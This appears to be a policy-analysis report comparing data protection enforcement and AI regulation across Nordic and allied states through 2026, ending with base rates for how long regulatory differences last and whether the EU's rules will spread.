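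The number of complaints is also a poor measure of how much goes wrong. An online form introduced in 2024 made it easier to complain, and so did AI. The authority counted 4 complaints written wholly or partly with AI in May 2024 and 54 in May 2025. The number of inspections fluctuates because one project can account for most of a year's total. Of the 55 inspections in 2025, 50 were checks, mostly by letter, on how municipalities protect pupils' data, and only one concerned a private organisation.

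The value of fines varies even more. Norway's two fines in 2025 totalled 4.25 million kroner, of which 4 million, against the telecoms company Telenor, was under appeal. In October 2026 the authority fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, 92 million kroner, about 22 times the previous year's total (Kaldestad, 2026, *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros*). That fine came six years after a 2020 complaint about data from the dating app Grindr. Grindr's own fine of 65 million kroner, in a case that also began in 2020, survived an appeal in October 2025. Fines elsewhere in Europe can be far larger. In November 2026 the Italian authority fined Meta 805 million euros, almost a hundred times the Xandr fine, for unauthorised access to the photo galleries of Android users (ABC Nyheter, 2026, *Meta får bot på over 800 millioner euro i Italia*).

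A fine may also be overturned on appeal and never paid. Norway's appeals board changed or overturned 8 of the 29 decisions it handled in 2024, according to Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), and the share has varied between 16 and 53 percent since 2018. Most of those decisions weren't fines, but the board's ruling on Meta cancelled a sum that would have been among the largest in Norwegian practice.

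Comparisons of fines between countries also reflect national law. Enforcement Tracker's *School in Skellefteå*, an entry in a database of published GDPR fines, puts Sweden's total at 46 of 3,051 recorded fines. Finland's total can't include ministries or municipalities, because its 2018 act doesn't allow them to be fined. In Denmark, the authority's recommendation becomes a fine only if a court agrees or the offender accepts it. In September 2025 the Danish authority found that the tax administration had taken an average of 100 days to answer people who asked to see their own data, though the GDPR normally allows one month. Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nytt om personvern*, reports that the authority responded with "serious criticism", which a count of fines would not include.

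A better comparison would show how several authorities responded to the same facts. The Meta case comes close, but such cases are rare and tend to involve global companies whose cases fall under the common procedure anyway.

### How the EU has tried to narrow the gaps

The EDPB is the main instrument. When authorities can't agree on a cross-border case, the board settles the dispute with a binding decision, as it first did in 2020. Under the urgency procedure it can act within weeks, as it did on Meta. It also publishes guidelines and opinions, which carry less weight. After the ban, Meta offered its European users a choice between consenting to tracking and paying for an ad-free version. The board said in an opinion that this would seldom produce valid consent. Meta asked the EU courts to annul the opinion and lost because it was only advisory, according to Ísland.is' *The Court of Justice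 of the European Union rejects the claims*. National authorities therefore still have to apply the opinion case by case.

Authorities have also differed in procedure, because each follows its own country's administrative law on matters such as deadlines and hearings. In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to harmonise these steps for cross-border cases. The regulation, which applies from 2 April 2027, sets a common standard for complaints and gives the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, with extensions for complex cases. The Norwegian government began consulting on its own version in the summer of 2026.

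The regulation will not affect most cases, because domestic disputes like the one in Skellefteå stay under national procedure. In 2025 the Norwegian authority was the lead authority in 50 new cross-border cases and a concerned authority in 381. Together these equal about 8 percent of the number of new cases it registered that year.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a wider and more contentious reform, amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the national lists of activities that require a risk assessment with one EU list, which should bring practice closer together. Organisations would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it is likely to put people at high risk. Norway received 3,016 breach reports in 2025 and closed 79 percent without further action, so this change could free a good deal of staff time.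 The number of reported breaches would also fall, even if security did not improve. The proposal would leave in place Denmark's court-imposed fines and Sweden's protection of publishers, which rest on national legal systems that the GDPR deliberately accommodated.

The record for this case is as follows.

- Layers: application above all. Content differs where the GDPR gives countries a choice, as on fines for public bodies, publishers and, since 2024, the age of consent. Timing differed by eight weeks.
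- Duration: the Danish and Swedish exceptions have lasted since 2018 and are older than the GDPR. The countries with tracing apps differed in design until December 2020, and the difference over Meta's advertising lasted about three and a half months.
- What ended it: a binding EDPB decision for Meta. For tracing apps, the Norwegian authority's ban and a design that Apple and Google supplied. Nothing has ended the differences over facial recognition, fines or publishers.
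- Driver: binding common law for the similarity of the text and for the quick end to the Meta dispute. Inherited law for Danish fines and Swedish publishers, with direct evidence in the GDPR's exception for Denmark and in the Swedish act. For facial recognition, different facts and different national provisions, with no clear sign that the authorities' attitudes differed. The authority's own priorities for Norway's action against Meta, although this rests on one case.

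## AI rules in allied states at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act (2024) is a regulation like the GDPR, so the Nordic countries are again applying one text through different authorities. Unlike the GDPR, it splits enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission. National authorities oversee the rules on uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or publishing deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video). The Commission oversees the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, including frontier AI. A country can regulate uses strictly and have no rules for frontier developers, or the reverse, so the two sets of rules need to be compared separately.

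The Act regulates uses of AI more strictly as their risk rises. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems in fields such as education, recruitment and critical infrastructure. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mostly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the transparency rules on 2 August 2026.

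### One Act at four stages

Each EU member state had to name its supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025. Pinto found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025) that some had still not finished a week before that date. Of the three Nordic members, only Denmark met the deadline.

| | Denmark | Finland | Sweden | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First national measure | Act in force 2 August 2025 | Act in force 1 January 2026 | Government decision of 4 June 2026 | None yet; bill planned for spring 2027 |
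| Number of authorities | 3 | 15 | 5 | Lead authority chosen |
| Coordinator | Agency for Digital Government | Traficom | Post and Telecom Authority | Communications Authority (Nkom) |
| Who fines | Courts, unless the offender admits guilt and pays | A penalty board for the most serious breaches, under the government's bill | Not covered by the decision | Not settled |
| Who oversaw the transparency rules in August 2026 | Nobody | Mainly Traficom | Post and Telecom Authority, with the data protection authority for some | The rules did not apply |

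The Danish act, Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025), covers only the banned practices. The Agency for Digital Government enforces most of the bans. The data protection authority enforces two, on predicting crimes from a person's profile and on sorting people by sensitive traits using their biometric data. The Court Administration oversees the courts' own administrative use of AI. Inspectors may enter business premises without a court order and temporarily stop the sale of a system that may be dangerous.

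Older Danish law affected the act in two ways. Breaking a ban is a criminal offence, so only a court can impose a fine unless the offender pleads guilty and agrees to pay. The same approach delayed a Danish furniture company's GDPR fine for years. The act also leaves out the EU's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. The likely reason is Denmark's opt-out from EU law on justice and home affairs, which also limits how the AI Act applies there, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

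Denmark then lost its lead. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Høring over udkast til forslag til lov om supplerende bestemmelser* (2025) opened a consultation that September on a wider law that would also cover high-risk systems and take effect in August 2026. The government introduced the bill, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026. The transparency rules therefore began to apply with no Danish authority to enforce them. In B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, complained that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to report it. The ministry promised to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible. Enforcement of the bans continued in the meantime, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September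 that the first inspections were complete.

Finland planned to meet the same deadline as Denmark. Its Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Government submits to Parliament legislation to implement the first phase* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the intended start, but the act took effect five months later. MLex's *New powers for Finnish data watchdog as EU’s AI Act takes effect* (2026) counts 15 regulators. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *AI Act* lists eight that supervise products and markets, such as the medicines agency and customs, and eight that protect fundamental rights, such as the ombudsman for equality. The data protection ombudsman is on both lists. Finland built the system on its existing market surveillance, just as it had used its existing test plates for automated cars. A second phase of legislation was still with the ministry in October 2026.

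Sweden appointed an inquiry in September 2024. The inquiry, Utredningen om AI-förordningen (2025), wanted "only necessary" national rules and proposed a law from August 2026. The disability federation Funktionsrätt Sverige (2026) summarises the plan as eleven market surveillance authorities coordinated by the Post and Telecom Authority. Before any such law, the government issued a temporary decision, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (Regeringen, 2026), which gives supervision to five authorities and expires on 31 December 2026. It specifies which authority handles areas such as credit scoring and medical devices, but creates no power to fine. Sweden will need a law or another decision to continue supervision in 2027.

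Denmark, Finland and Sweden all belong to Falkner and Treib's "world of law observance", yet Finland was five months late, Sweden was ten months late, and Denmark met the first deadline but missed the next. None of them resisted the AI Act. An election interrupted one bill, and Sweden's usual process of appointing an inquiry, consulting on its report and then legislating took longer than the EU allowed.

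### Norway's delay and the EU's

Norway's government sent out a draft AI law in the summer of 2025 and planned for it to take effect in late summer 2026. Under the plan described in CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway*, Nkom would be in charge of supervision, and the data protection authority and a new body called KI Norge would help run a test environment for companies. By August 2026 the bill had slipped to spring 2027. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reports that the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, told the news agency NTB that progress depended partly on negotiations with the EU over EEA adaptations. Norwegian companies must nevertheless follow the EU's AI Act if their systems are for use in the EU.

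Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus* shows that little of this delay was deliberate. An unnamed industry figure complained that Norway could have used the EEA's slowness to spare its start-ups the rules for up to two years, but that the government wanted them to apply at once. The business association Abelia reported that young companies were looking towards the UK, yet it wanted Norwegian law to be as close as possible to the EU's so that its members could sell there. Even the opposition Progress Party supported tough AI rules. The EEA procedure therefore explains the gap better than Norwegian politics does, which was not the case for Norway's gene technology law.

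The EU also delayed its timetable. Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, became law on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026). It made three changes to the timetable.

- Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and biometrics will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.
- Rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
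- Companies whose systems generated synthetic content before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark that content in a machine-readable way.

The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only delay the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. The postponement also favours convergence. If Norway passes its law in 2027, it could have the high-risk rules in force at the same time as the EU, and only its bans and transparency rules would be late. Norway began consulting on the amendments on 30 October 2026, according to Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*.

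### EU ideas in Nordic policy before the Act

The EU influenced Nordic AI policy before the AI Act. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (af Malmborg and Trondal, 2021) examines whether the Commission could coordinate national policies merely by setting the terms of the debate, at a time when the EU had only non-binding strategies and plans for AI. The study uses a systematic search for policy documents, analysis of their language and interviews with officials.

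*Discursive framing and organizational venues* tested whether EU ideas appear in national policy and whether countries with more organisational capacity, meaning staff and agencies able to develop policy, adopt more of them. It found support for both hypotheses. Key parts of the EU's vocabulary entered Nordic documents, but how much each country adopted varied with its capacity. Polcumpally's (2023) summary of the paper adds that Nordic documents began to refer to EU frameworks in 2018 and that private companies largely shaped Finland's policy.

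This is communication between governments before any legal duty existed. But it is weak evidence about rules, because a strategy paper can borrow an EU phrase without changing what anyone must do. It also doesn't show whether the EU influenced the Nordic governments, since they and the Commission were all reading the same international discussion of "trustworthy" AI. Capacity remains a plausible explanation for the differences since 2025, when governments had to find authorities and staff to supervise the same Act.

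### What frontier developers must do

The EU's rules for frontier models apply according to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Compute is an imperfect measure of how capable a model is, but a developer can estimate it before the model exists. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

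A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment did not postpone them. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, the experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout, and a developer may object to an appointment if it gives reasons.

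The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on the safety tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In December 2025, in Executive Order 14365, Trump told the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models, although the Senate had already voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules.

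State laws have therefore filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026) credits New York with adding incident reporting, but California already required it. The paper also describes Illinois's SB 315, which the state legislature passed in 2026, as the first bill in the country to require independent safety audits.

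The federal government has meanwhile turned to voluntary promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was signed on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

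Of the allied states compared here, South Korea is the only one outside the EU with a national law that sets binding duties for the largest models. That law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026. The table compares the states' rules for frontier developers. Its entries for the UK, Canada and Australia describe the position at the end of 2025.

| | Legal force | Who is covered | Duties | Highest penalty |
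|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Binding since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
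| New York | Binding from January 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea | Binding since January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines | Models above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send results to the ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
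| US federal government | Voluntary Accord | Six named companies | Safety team, outside auditor | None |
| Japan | 2025 Act without sanctions | All AI businesses | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| UK | No frontier law; government had announced one in 2024 | Companies that agree to it | Testing by the AI Security Institute | None |
| Canada | No law; bill lapsed in January 2025 | Companies that sign a 2023 code | Voluntary risk management | None |
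| Australia | No law; government chose to rely on existing ones | Companies that follow its guidance | Voluntary risk management | None |

New Zealand also relies on its existing law, and Norway has no binding frontier rules until it adopts the AI Act.

The largest difference is whether binding frontier rules exist at all, and most of these governments have none. The existing rules are similar in design, and each uses a compute threshold. The 10²⁶ threshold in the Californian, New York and Korean rules first appeared in Biden's executive order and is still used although that order was revoked. Holzinger and colleagues found that governments usually copy the idea of a rule more readily than its numbers, so it is unusual for a number to spread like this without a shared law. One reason may be that nobody had a better figure.

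Because the EU's threshold is a tenth of the others, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations has the full systemic-risk duties in the EU but none of the frontier duties in California, New York or South Korea. The penalties differ even more. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum penalty in the EU is €300 million, about 15,000 times the maximum in South Korea. A company therefore has much stronger financial reasons to follow the EU's rules than South Korea's, even where the two require the same thing.

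*One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, by Xiaotong Sun of the University of Turku, attributes the differences between AI rules in the EU, the US and China to their values, industries and institutions. It adopts Anu Bradford's description of the American approach as market-driven and the European one as rights-based. It also points to lobbying by technology companies in Washington. These explanations are plausible, but comparing three such different jurisdictions can't show which one matters most. Values don't explain well why California and the US federal government took different paths, since they share a constitution, an industry and much of their public. The clearer causes there are institutional, because a state can legislate when Congress is deadlocked, and only Congress or a court can overrule it.

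### Rules on particular uses

Allied states differ less on some AI issues, such as labelling, than on frontier models. The EU's transparency rules, South Korea's Act and proposals in several American states all require disclosure that content comes from AI, although the content covered and the labels required vary. China, which isn't one of these allies, has a similar requirement.

Allied governments have also acted against sexual deepfakes. The EU's 2026 amendment bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The United States passed a federal law in 2025 against publishing such images, and Britain made creating them a crime. No treaty obliged any of these governments to act. Victims, child protection groups and parties on both the left and the right wanted restrictions, and few companies would publicly defend the practice. Sweden dropped its camera permit for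 drones for a similar reason.

In hiring, California applies its discrimination law to employment decisions that use AI, while the EU's more detailed duties for recruitment systems do not start until December 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal statute. The March 2026 framework would leave states some room to regulate hiring, since it would let them protect consumers but not regulate how companies develop models. Nearly 40 states pursued AI legislation of some kind in 2025, so an employer operating across the United States may face more differences in rules than one operating across the EU.

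### Eleven rulebooks, paragraph by paragraph

The number of laws reveals little about their content. Johannes Fritz and Tommaso Giardini, who run the Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, coded 11 comprehensive AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and identified 70 requirements that implement the OECD AI Principles. These principles, which 47 governments have endorsed, cover inclusivity, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability.

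They found that the rulebooks differ in three respects even though their authors share the principles.

1. **Priorities.** More than 40 percent of the EU's requirements concern accountability and 15 percent fairness. China devotes over 30 percent to fairness.
2. **Instruments.** To make AI fair, both the EU and China require protection against discrimination and of personal data. China adds content moderation, and the EU adds human oversight.
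3. **Details.** Under the heading of discrimination, China requires recommendation algorithms not to charge people different prices unfairly. The EU bans social scoring and makes developers of high-risk systems check their training data for bias.

The approach shows more than a count of statutes does, but its percentages measure how much text a subject gets, so one strict sentence counts for less than ten mild ones. Some of the rulebooks were only bills, such as Canada's, which never became law, so part of the divergence was between proposals. The study covers AI in general, and safety duties for frontier models are only a small part of it.

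All four binding frontier laws in the table require developers to manage risks and deal with incidents, so they agree on the principle and largely on the instrument. The laws differ in their details, as Fritz and Giardini's example of incident reporting would suggest. Fritz and Giardini found that incident rules differ on deadlines, content and which authority to notify, and that a company may have to file several reports in each market when it should be fixing the problem.

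The EU's code of practice and California's law have different rules for reporting incidents, though someone who read only summaries of them would probably think they were the same. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and nobody is hurt, a developer that follows the EU code has to report the theft within five days. The developer would owe California no report, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. If the thieves later use the model and somebody dies, the EU code allows ten days to report the death, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

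Fritz and Giardini fear that such differences will drive companies out of whole markets, and mention Meta's delayed launch of AI tools in the EU. They propose making rules compatible, as Singapore and the United States did by mapping their voluntary risk frameworks onto each other, rather than adopting one global rulebook. The problem may be smaller for frontier developers than for start-ups, since the few companies that cross the thresholds can afford lawyers in every jurisdiction.

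### Who has signed what

Allied governments have also made promises to one another, but most are not binding, and the participants vary from one to the next.

| | Who joined | Notable absences | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | The G7 and the EU | No allied government outside the G7 took part in drafting as a member | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US | Norway, New Zealand | No |
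| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | The EU, Norway, the UK and the US at first; Canada and Japan in 2025 | Australia, New Zealand and South Korea had not signed by early 2025 | Yes, for states that ratify |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | The US, China, Google, Meta | No |

The network of safety institutes is the most practical of these. Its members run or support bodies that test advanced models, and they compare methods. In that respect it resembles JARUS, the expert group in which aviation authorities prepared drone rules before the EU made them binding. Denmark, Finland and Sweden take part only through the EU. The British and American institutes have dropped "safety" from their names, and the network now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. The testing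 has continued, but a shared method of measuring risk doesn't commit a government to act on the results.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest thing these states have to a shared AI law. It requires states that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. But each state may decide how to deal with private companies, and the convention sets no thresholds or tests for frontier models.

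The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The American government did not join the Call. It had also refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as had Britain. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Call and are among the six companies that agreed to the White House deadlines. Google and Meta agreed to the deadlines but did not sign the Call. Several of the leading American developers have therefore promised some form of outside scrutiny to at least one government, but each promise is voluntary and the governments define the scrutiny separately.

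Norway is not a founding member of the institute network, but Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that its government is working on an AI safety strategy. Researchers in Norway have warned about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. The strategy could give Norway a policy on frontier risks before it has a law on AI.

### Whether publics differ as much as laws

Most people in most countries want governments to regulate AI. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 70 percent considered regulation necessary. Computer Weekly cites a survey by the engineering firm Ramboll in which about 70 percent of Norwegians wanted strict rules. Support is high in countries with and without binding rules, so it can't by itself explain why their rules differ.

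Attitudes to AI vary more between countries than support for rules does, but they don't match the laws. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether AI made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans and Australians were more concerned than excited, among the highest shares in the survey, and neither country has a national law on frontier AI. South Koreans were the least concerned, at 16 percent, and their parliament passed one. People can worry about AI without wanting rules, and South Korea's Act also promotes the AI industry, which may have appealed to an optimistic public. Still, this pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if public concern led to strict laws.

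A narrower survey, on the use of AI in policing and the military, also found little difference between Germans and Americans, who live under very different laws, as Gundani-Charumbira reports. Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, presented the results from 9,000 people in nine countries. Germans and Americans both rated most uses above the middle of a seven-point scale and resisted weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control. The best predictor of support was how much benefit a person expected from AI in general, and nationality mattered less.

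Jungherr concludes that the important gap is between elites and everyone else, with officials in Brussels and Berlin more comfortable using regulation to protect established industries and officials in Washington more open to new firms. The survey is better evidence that the two publics are alike than that their officials differ, because it didn't survey officials. It also asked about soldiers and police, while the AI Act excludes military uses and most frontier laws concern what developers do before release. Few voters have heard of these developer duties, so governments probably have more freedom to differ on them than they had on GM food.

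## How to turn the evidence into a forecast

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases (the reference class). Records of how the earlier cases ended provide a rough base rate for how long similar countries keep different rules and for what makes them stop.

### Fifteen differences in one table

The table lists the main differences from those records, ordered by how much law the countries shared when each one arose.

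| Shared law | Difference | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Screening of foreign investment | About a century | Four national laws within about five years |
| None | Fertility treatment for single women | More than 30 years | Separate national votes, the last in Norway |
| None | Egg donation | 18 years | A Norwegian vote after a coalition pact collapsed |
| None | Drone safety rules | About 16 years | An EU regulation |
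| None | Sweden's camera permit for drones | 9 months | A Swedish vote |
| None | Testing embryos for abnormal chromosome numbers | Still open | Nothing yet |
| EU framework | Legal status of gene-edited plants | 4 years | An EU court judgment |
| EU framework | Norway's extra criteria for GM products | 33 years so far | Nothing yet |
| EU framework | Votes and bans on older GM crops | 23 years so far | Nothing yet |
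| Traffic treaty | Testing laws for automated vehicles | 9 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Traffic treaty | Recognition of Tesla's driver assistance | 5 months between Denmark and Finland, still open in Sweden and Norway | For Finland, a change to the product |
| Same EU text | Danish court fines, Swedish protection of publishers | 8 years so far | Nothing yet |
| Same EU text | Facial recognition | 7 years so far | Nothing yet |
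| Same EU text | Contact-tracing apps | 8 months | A Norwegian ban, and software from Apple and Google |
| Same EU text | Meta's advertising | 3.5 months | A binding decision by the European Data Protection Board |

Eight of the fifteen differences have ended and one, over Tesla, is half settled. How much law the countries shared is a poor guide to how long their differences lasted. Under the same data protection text, one dispute ended in three and a half months while others have run for seven or eight years. It mattered more whether an institution had the power to settle the specific point in dispute. The EU's court could rule on gene-edited plants and the European Data Protection Board could rule on Meta, and each did when asked. Nobody can make Denmark let its data protection authority impose fines, because the shared text allows Denmark an exception.

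Where no such body existed, differences mostly ended through national votes whose timing depended on domestic politics, as with Sweden's camera permit and Norway's ban on egg donation.

Eleven of the fifteen differences lasted more than two years. Taken at face value, that gives a new difference at best a one in four chance of closing within two years. But the sample is tiny and not random. Differences that close within weeks seldom get an article, so the table probably exaggerates how long differences last, but those still open will last longer than it shows. The rows also overlap, since at least six involve Norwegian decisions, and some starting dates are arbitrary. For example, the table dates the drone difference from 2004, when hardly anyone flew a drone.

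The environmental study by Holzinger and colleagues is a better guide to whether a rule exists at all, because it included forty policies regardless of whether countries differed on them. Frontier AI looks like it is in the early stage of the cycle the study found, when pioneers legislate and other countries wait. If so, differences between countries should grow before they shrink.

### How far the cases carry over to frontier AI

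Allied states share no legislature or court, so the rows without shared law are the closest match. No court can bind both the United States and Japan the way the EU's 2018 judgment on edited plants bound its member states. Still, frontier AI differs from fertility treatment in ways that should make countries' rules converge faster.

The most important factor is that a handful of developers sell the same models nearly everywhere, so they face every government's rules at once and have a reason to want those rules to be compatible. In Japan, for example, a government working group published an outline on 18 November 2026 for revising the country's 2025 AI law, which has no penalties. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Japanese arm had told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and had asked for a system in which one model evaluation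 and one report would count in every country. Google asked the group to avoid duties that apply before a release. In the outline, the group says Japan should harmonise its rules with foreign ones to spare global companies extra work.

Shared technical methods also help. The AI safety institutes could supply them, as the expert group JARUS did for drones. The Japanese outline would expand the role of Japan's institute, and Britain has offered to share its institute's expertise with other countries, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

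The third reason is that some harms cross borders, and in the autumn of 2026 these were already prompting several governments to respond. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September American senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill amid concern over recent cyber incidents and developers losing control of their models. In October the British government said it would consider ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Japan's working group gave cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unexpected behaviour by AI systems as its reasons for binding rules. Denmark and its neighbours never shared a comparable alarm about egg donation. The nearest parallel is the recent wave of investment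 screening laws.

Other features of frontier AI have the opposite effect. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States would bear much of the cost of strict rules while other countries would share the benefit. California, home to several of these companies, still passed an AI safety law, SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) presents the law as good for both innovation and safety. But *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* (AI Safety Newsletter) calls it a weaker sequel to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. A large domestic industry may therefore affect how strict a rule is more than whether one exists.

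Security rivalry is harder to judge. A common danger can unite allies, but each still wants to control its own response, as when Denmark alone grounded private drones in 2025. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government has tabled a clause that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. If several allies take such powers, an American company could face conflicting orders about the same model.

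Changes of government may matter most over a two-year forecast. President Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting rule for frontier developers when he took office, Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and a Danish election stopped a bill that no party had rejected. Neither the technology nor the public's view of it changed much in any of these cases.

### Whether the EU's rules will spread

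The most detailed forecast of EU influence on AI rules predates the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the European Commission's draft of the Act and concluded that both forms of the Brussels effect, through companies and through governments, were likely for parts of it.

Siegmann and Anderljung argue that once a company has an EU-compliant product, selling it everywhere can be cheaper than also maintaining a laxer version for the rest of the world, which may have to be split off early in development. Companies have more reason to do this where customers won't leave over a modest rise in price or loss of quality, so they expected it for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and government uses, whose markets are more regional. High-risk systems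 as a whole made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

They gave four reasons why governments might copy the EU:

- Officials may think the EU's law is good and consistent with their own aims.
- The EU may promote its approach in international bodies.
- Companies that already comply face little extra burden from a similar law at home, and a government may want to spare them a conflicting one.
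- The EU may attach conditions, for instance in trade rules.

So far the evidence is mixed. The prediction about high-risk products is untested, because those rules will not apply until December 2027. The draft had no special duties for general-purpose models, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that legislators might add some, and legislators later did. The two researchers also expected little influence from Washington, since the United States was unlikely to pass stricter laws than the EU. The United States has not passed stricter federal statutes, but South Korea's compute threshold matches the American one, not the EU's.

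Japan's outline shows how selective copying can be. It cites both the EU and Californian laws as reasons to act, so their separate influence can't be measured. But it rejects a general law covering all AI risks, the most distinctive feature of the EU's approach. Penalties would apply only when a company ignores a demand for information or an order, whereas the EU can fine a developer directly for breaching its duties.

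For frontier models, a de facto Brussels effect is plausible for safety testing and security. A developer trains a model once, so a safety test or a defence against theft that satisfies the EU protects users everywhere. The effect is much weaker for labels, release dates and incident reports, which are easy to vary by country.

A forum post, *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, argues that the effect depends on the speed of AI progress. If progress is gradual and commercial, all five of Bradford's conditions hold. In a race for a decisive lead, three of them fail:

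1. The EU market is no longer large enough to matter, because winning the race is worth more than European sales.
2. The EU can't regulate effectively, because member states block rules that conflict with their national interests.
3. Developers can move away from the rules, or lose to rivals that do.

This is a serious objection, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has voiced concern about AI systems that help build their own successors, which could bring about such a race. The objection's weak point is its claim about market size. A developer that pays for its computers out of worldwide sales, rather than with government money, may need European customers more during a race. The post's author acknowledged in the comments that a fast pace need not bring state control and that combining the two was a simplification. Another commenter expected managers and shareholders who worry about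 losing control of AI to welcome some rules, which fits what Anthropic told the Japanese working group.

### Whether small states can lead by example

Some advocates of better AI policy hope that the Nordic countries can influence larger ones. They argue that small, trusted and well-run states can try out a rule cheaply, that a success gives campaigners elsewhere a model to point to, and that these states' diplomats can then promote it in international bodies. Earlier cases give this some support. Notably, Denmark's coexistence rules for GM crops appear to have influenced its neighbours.

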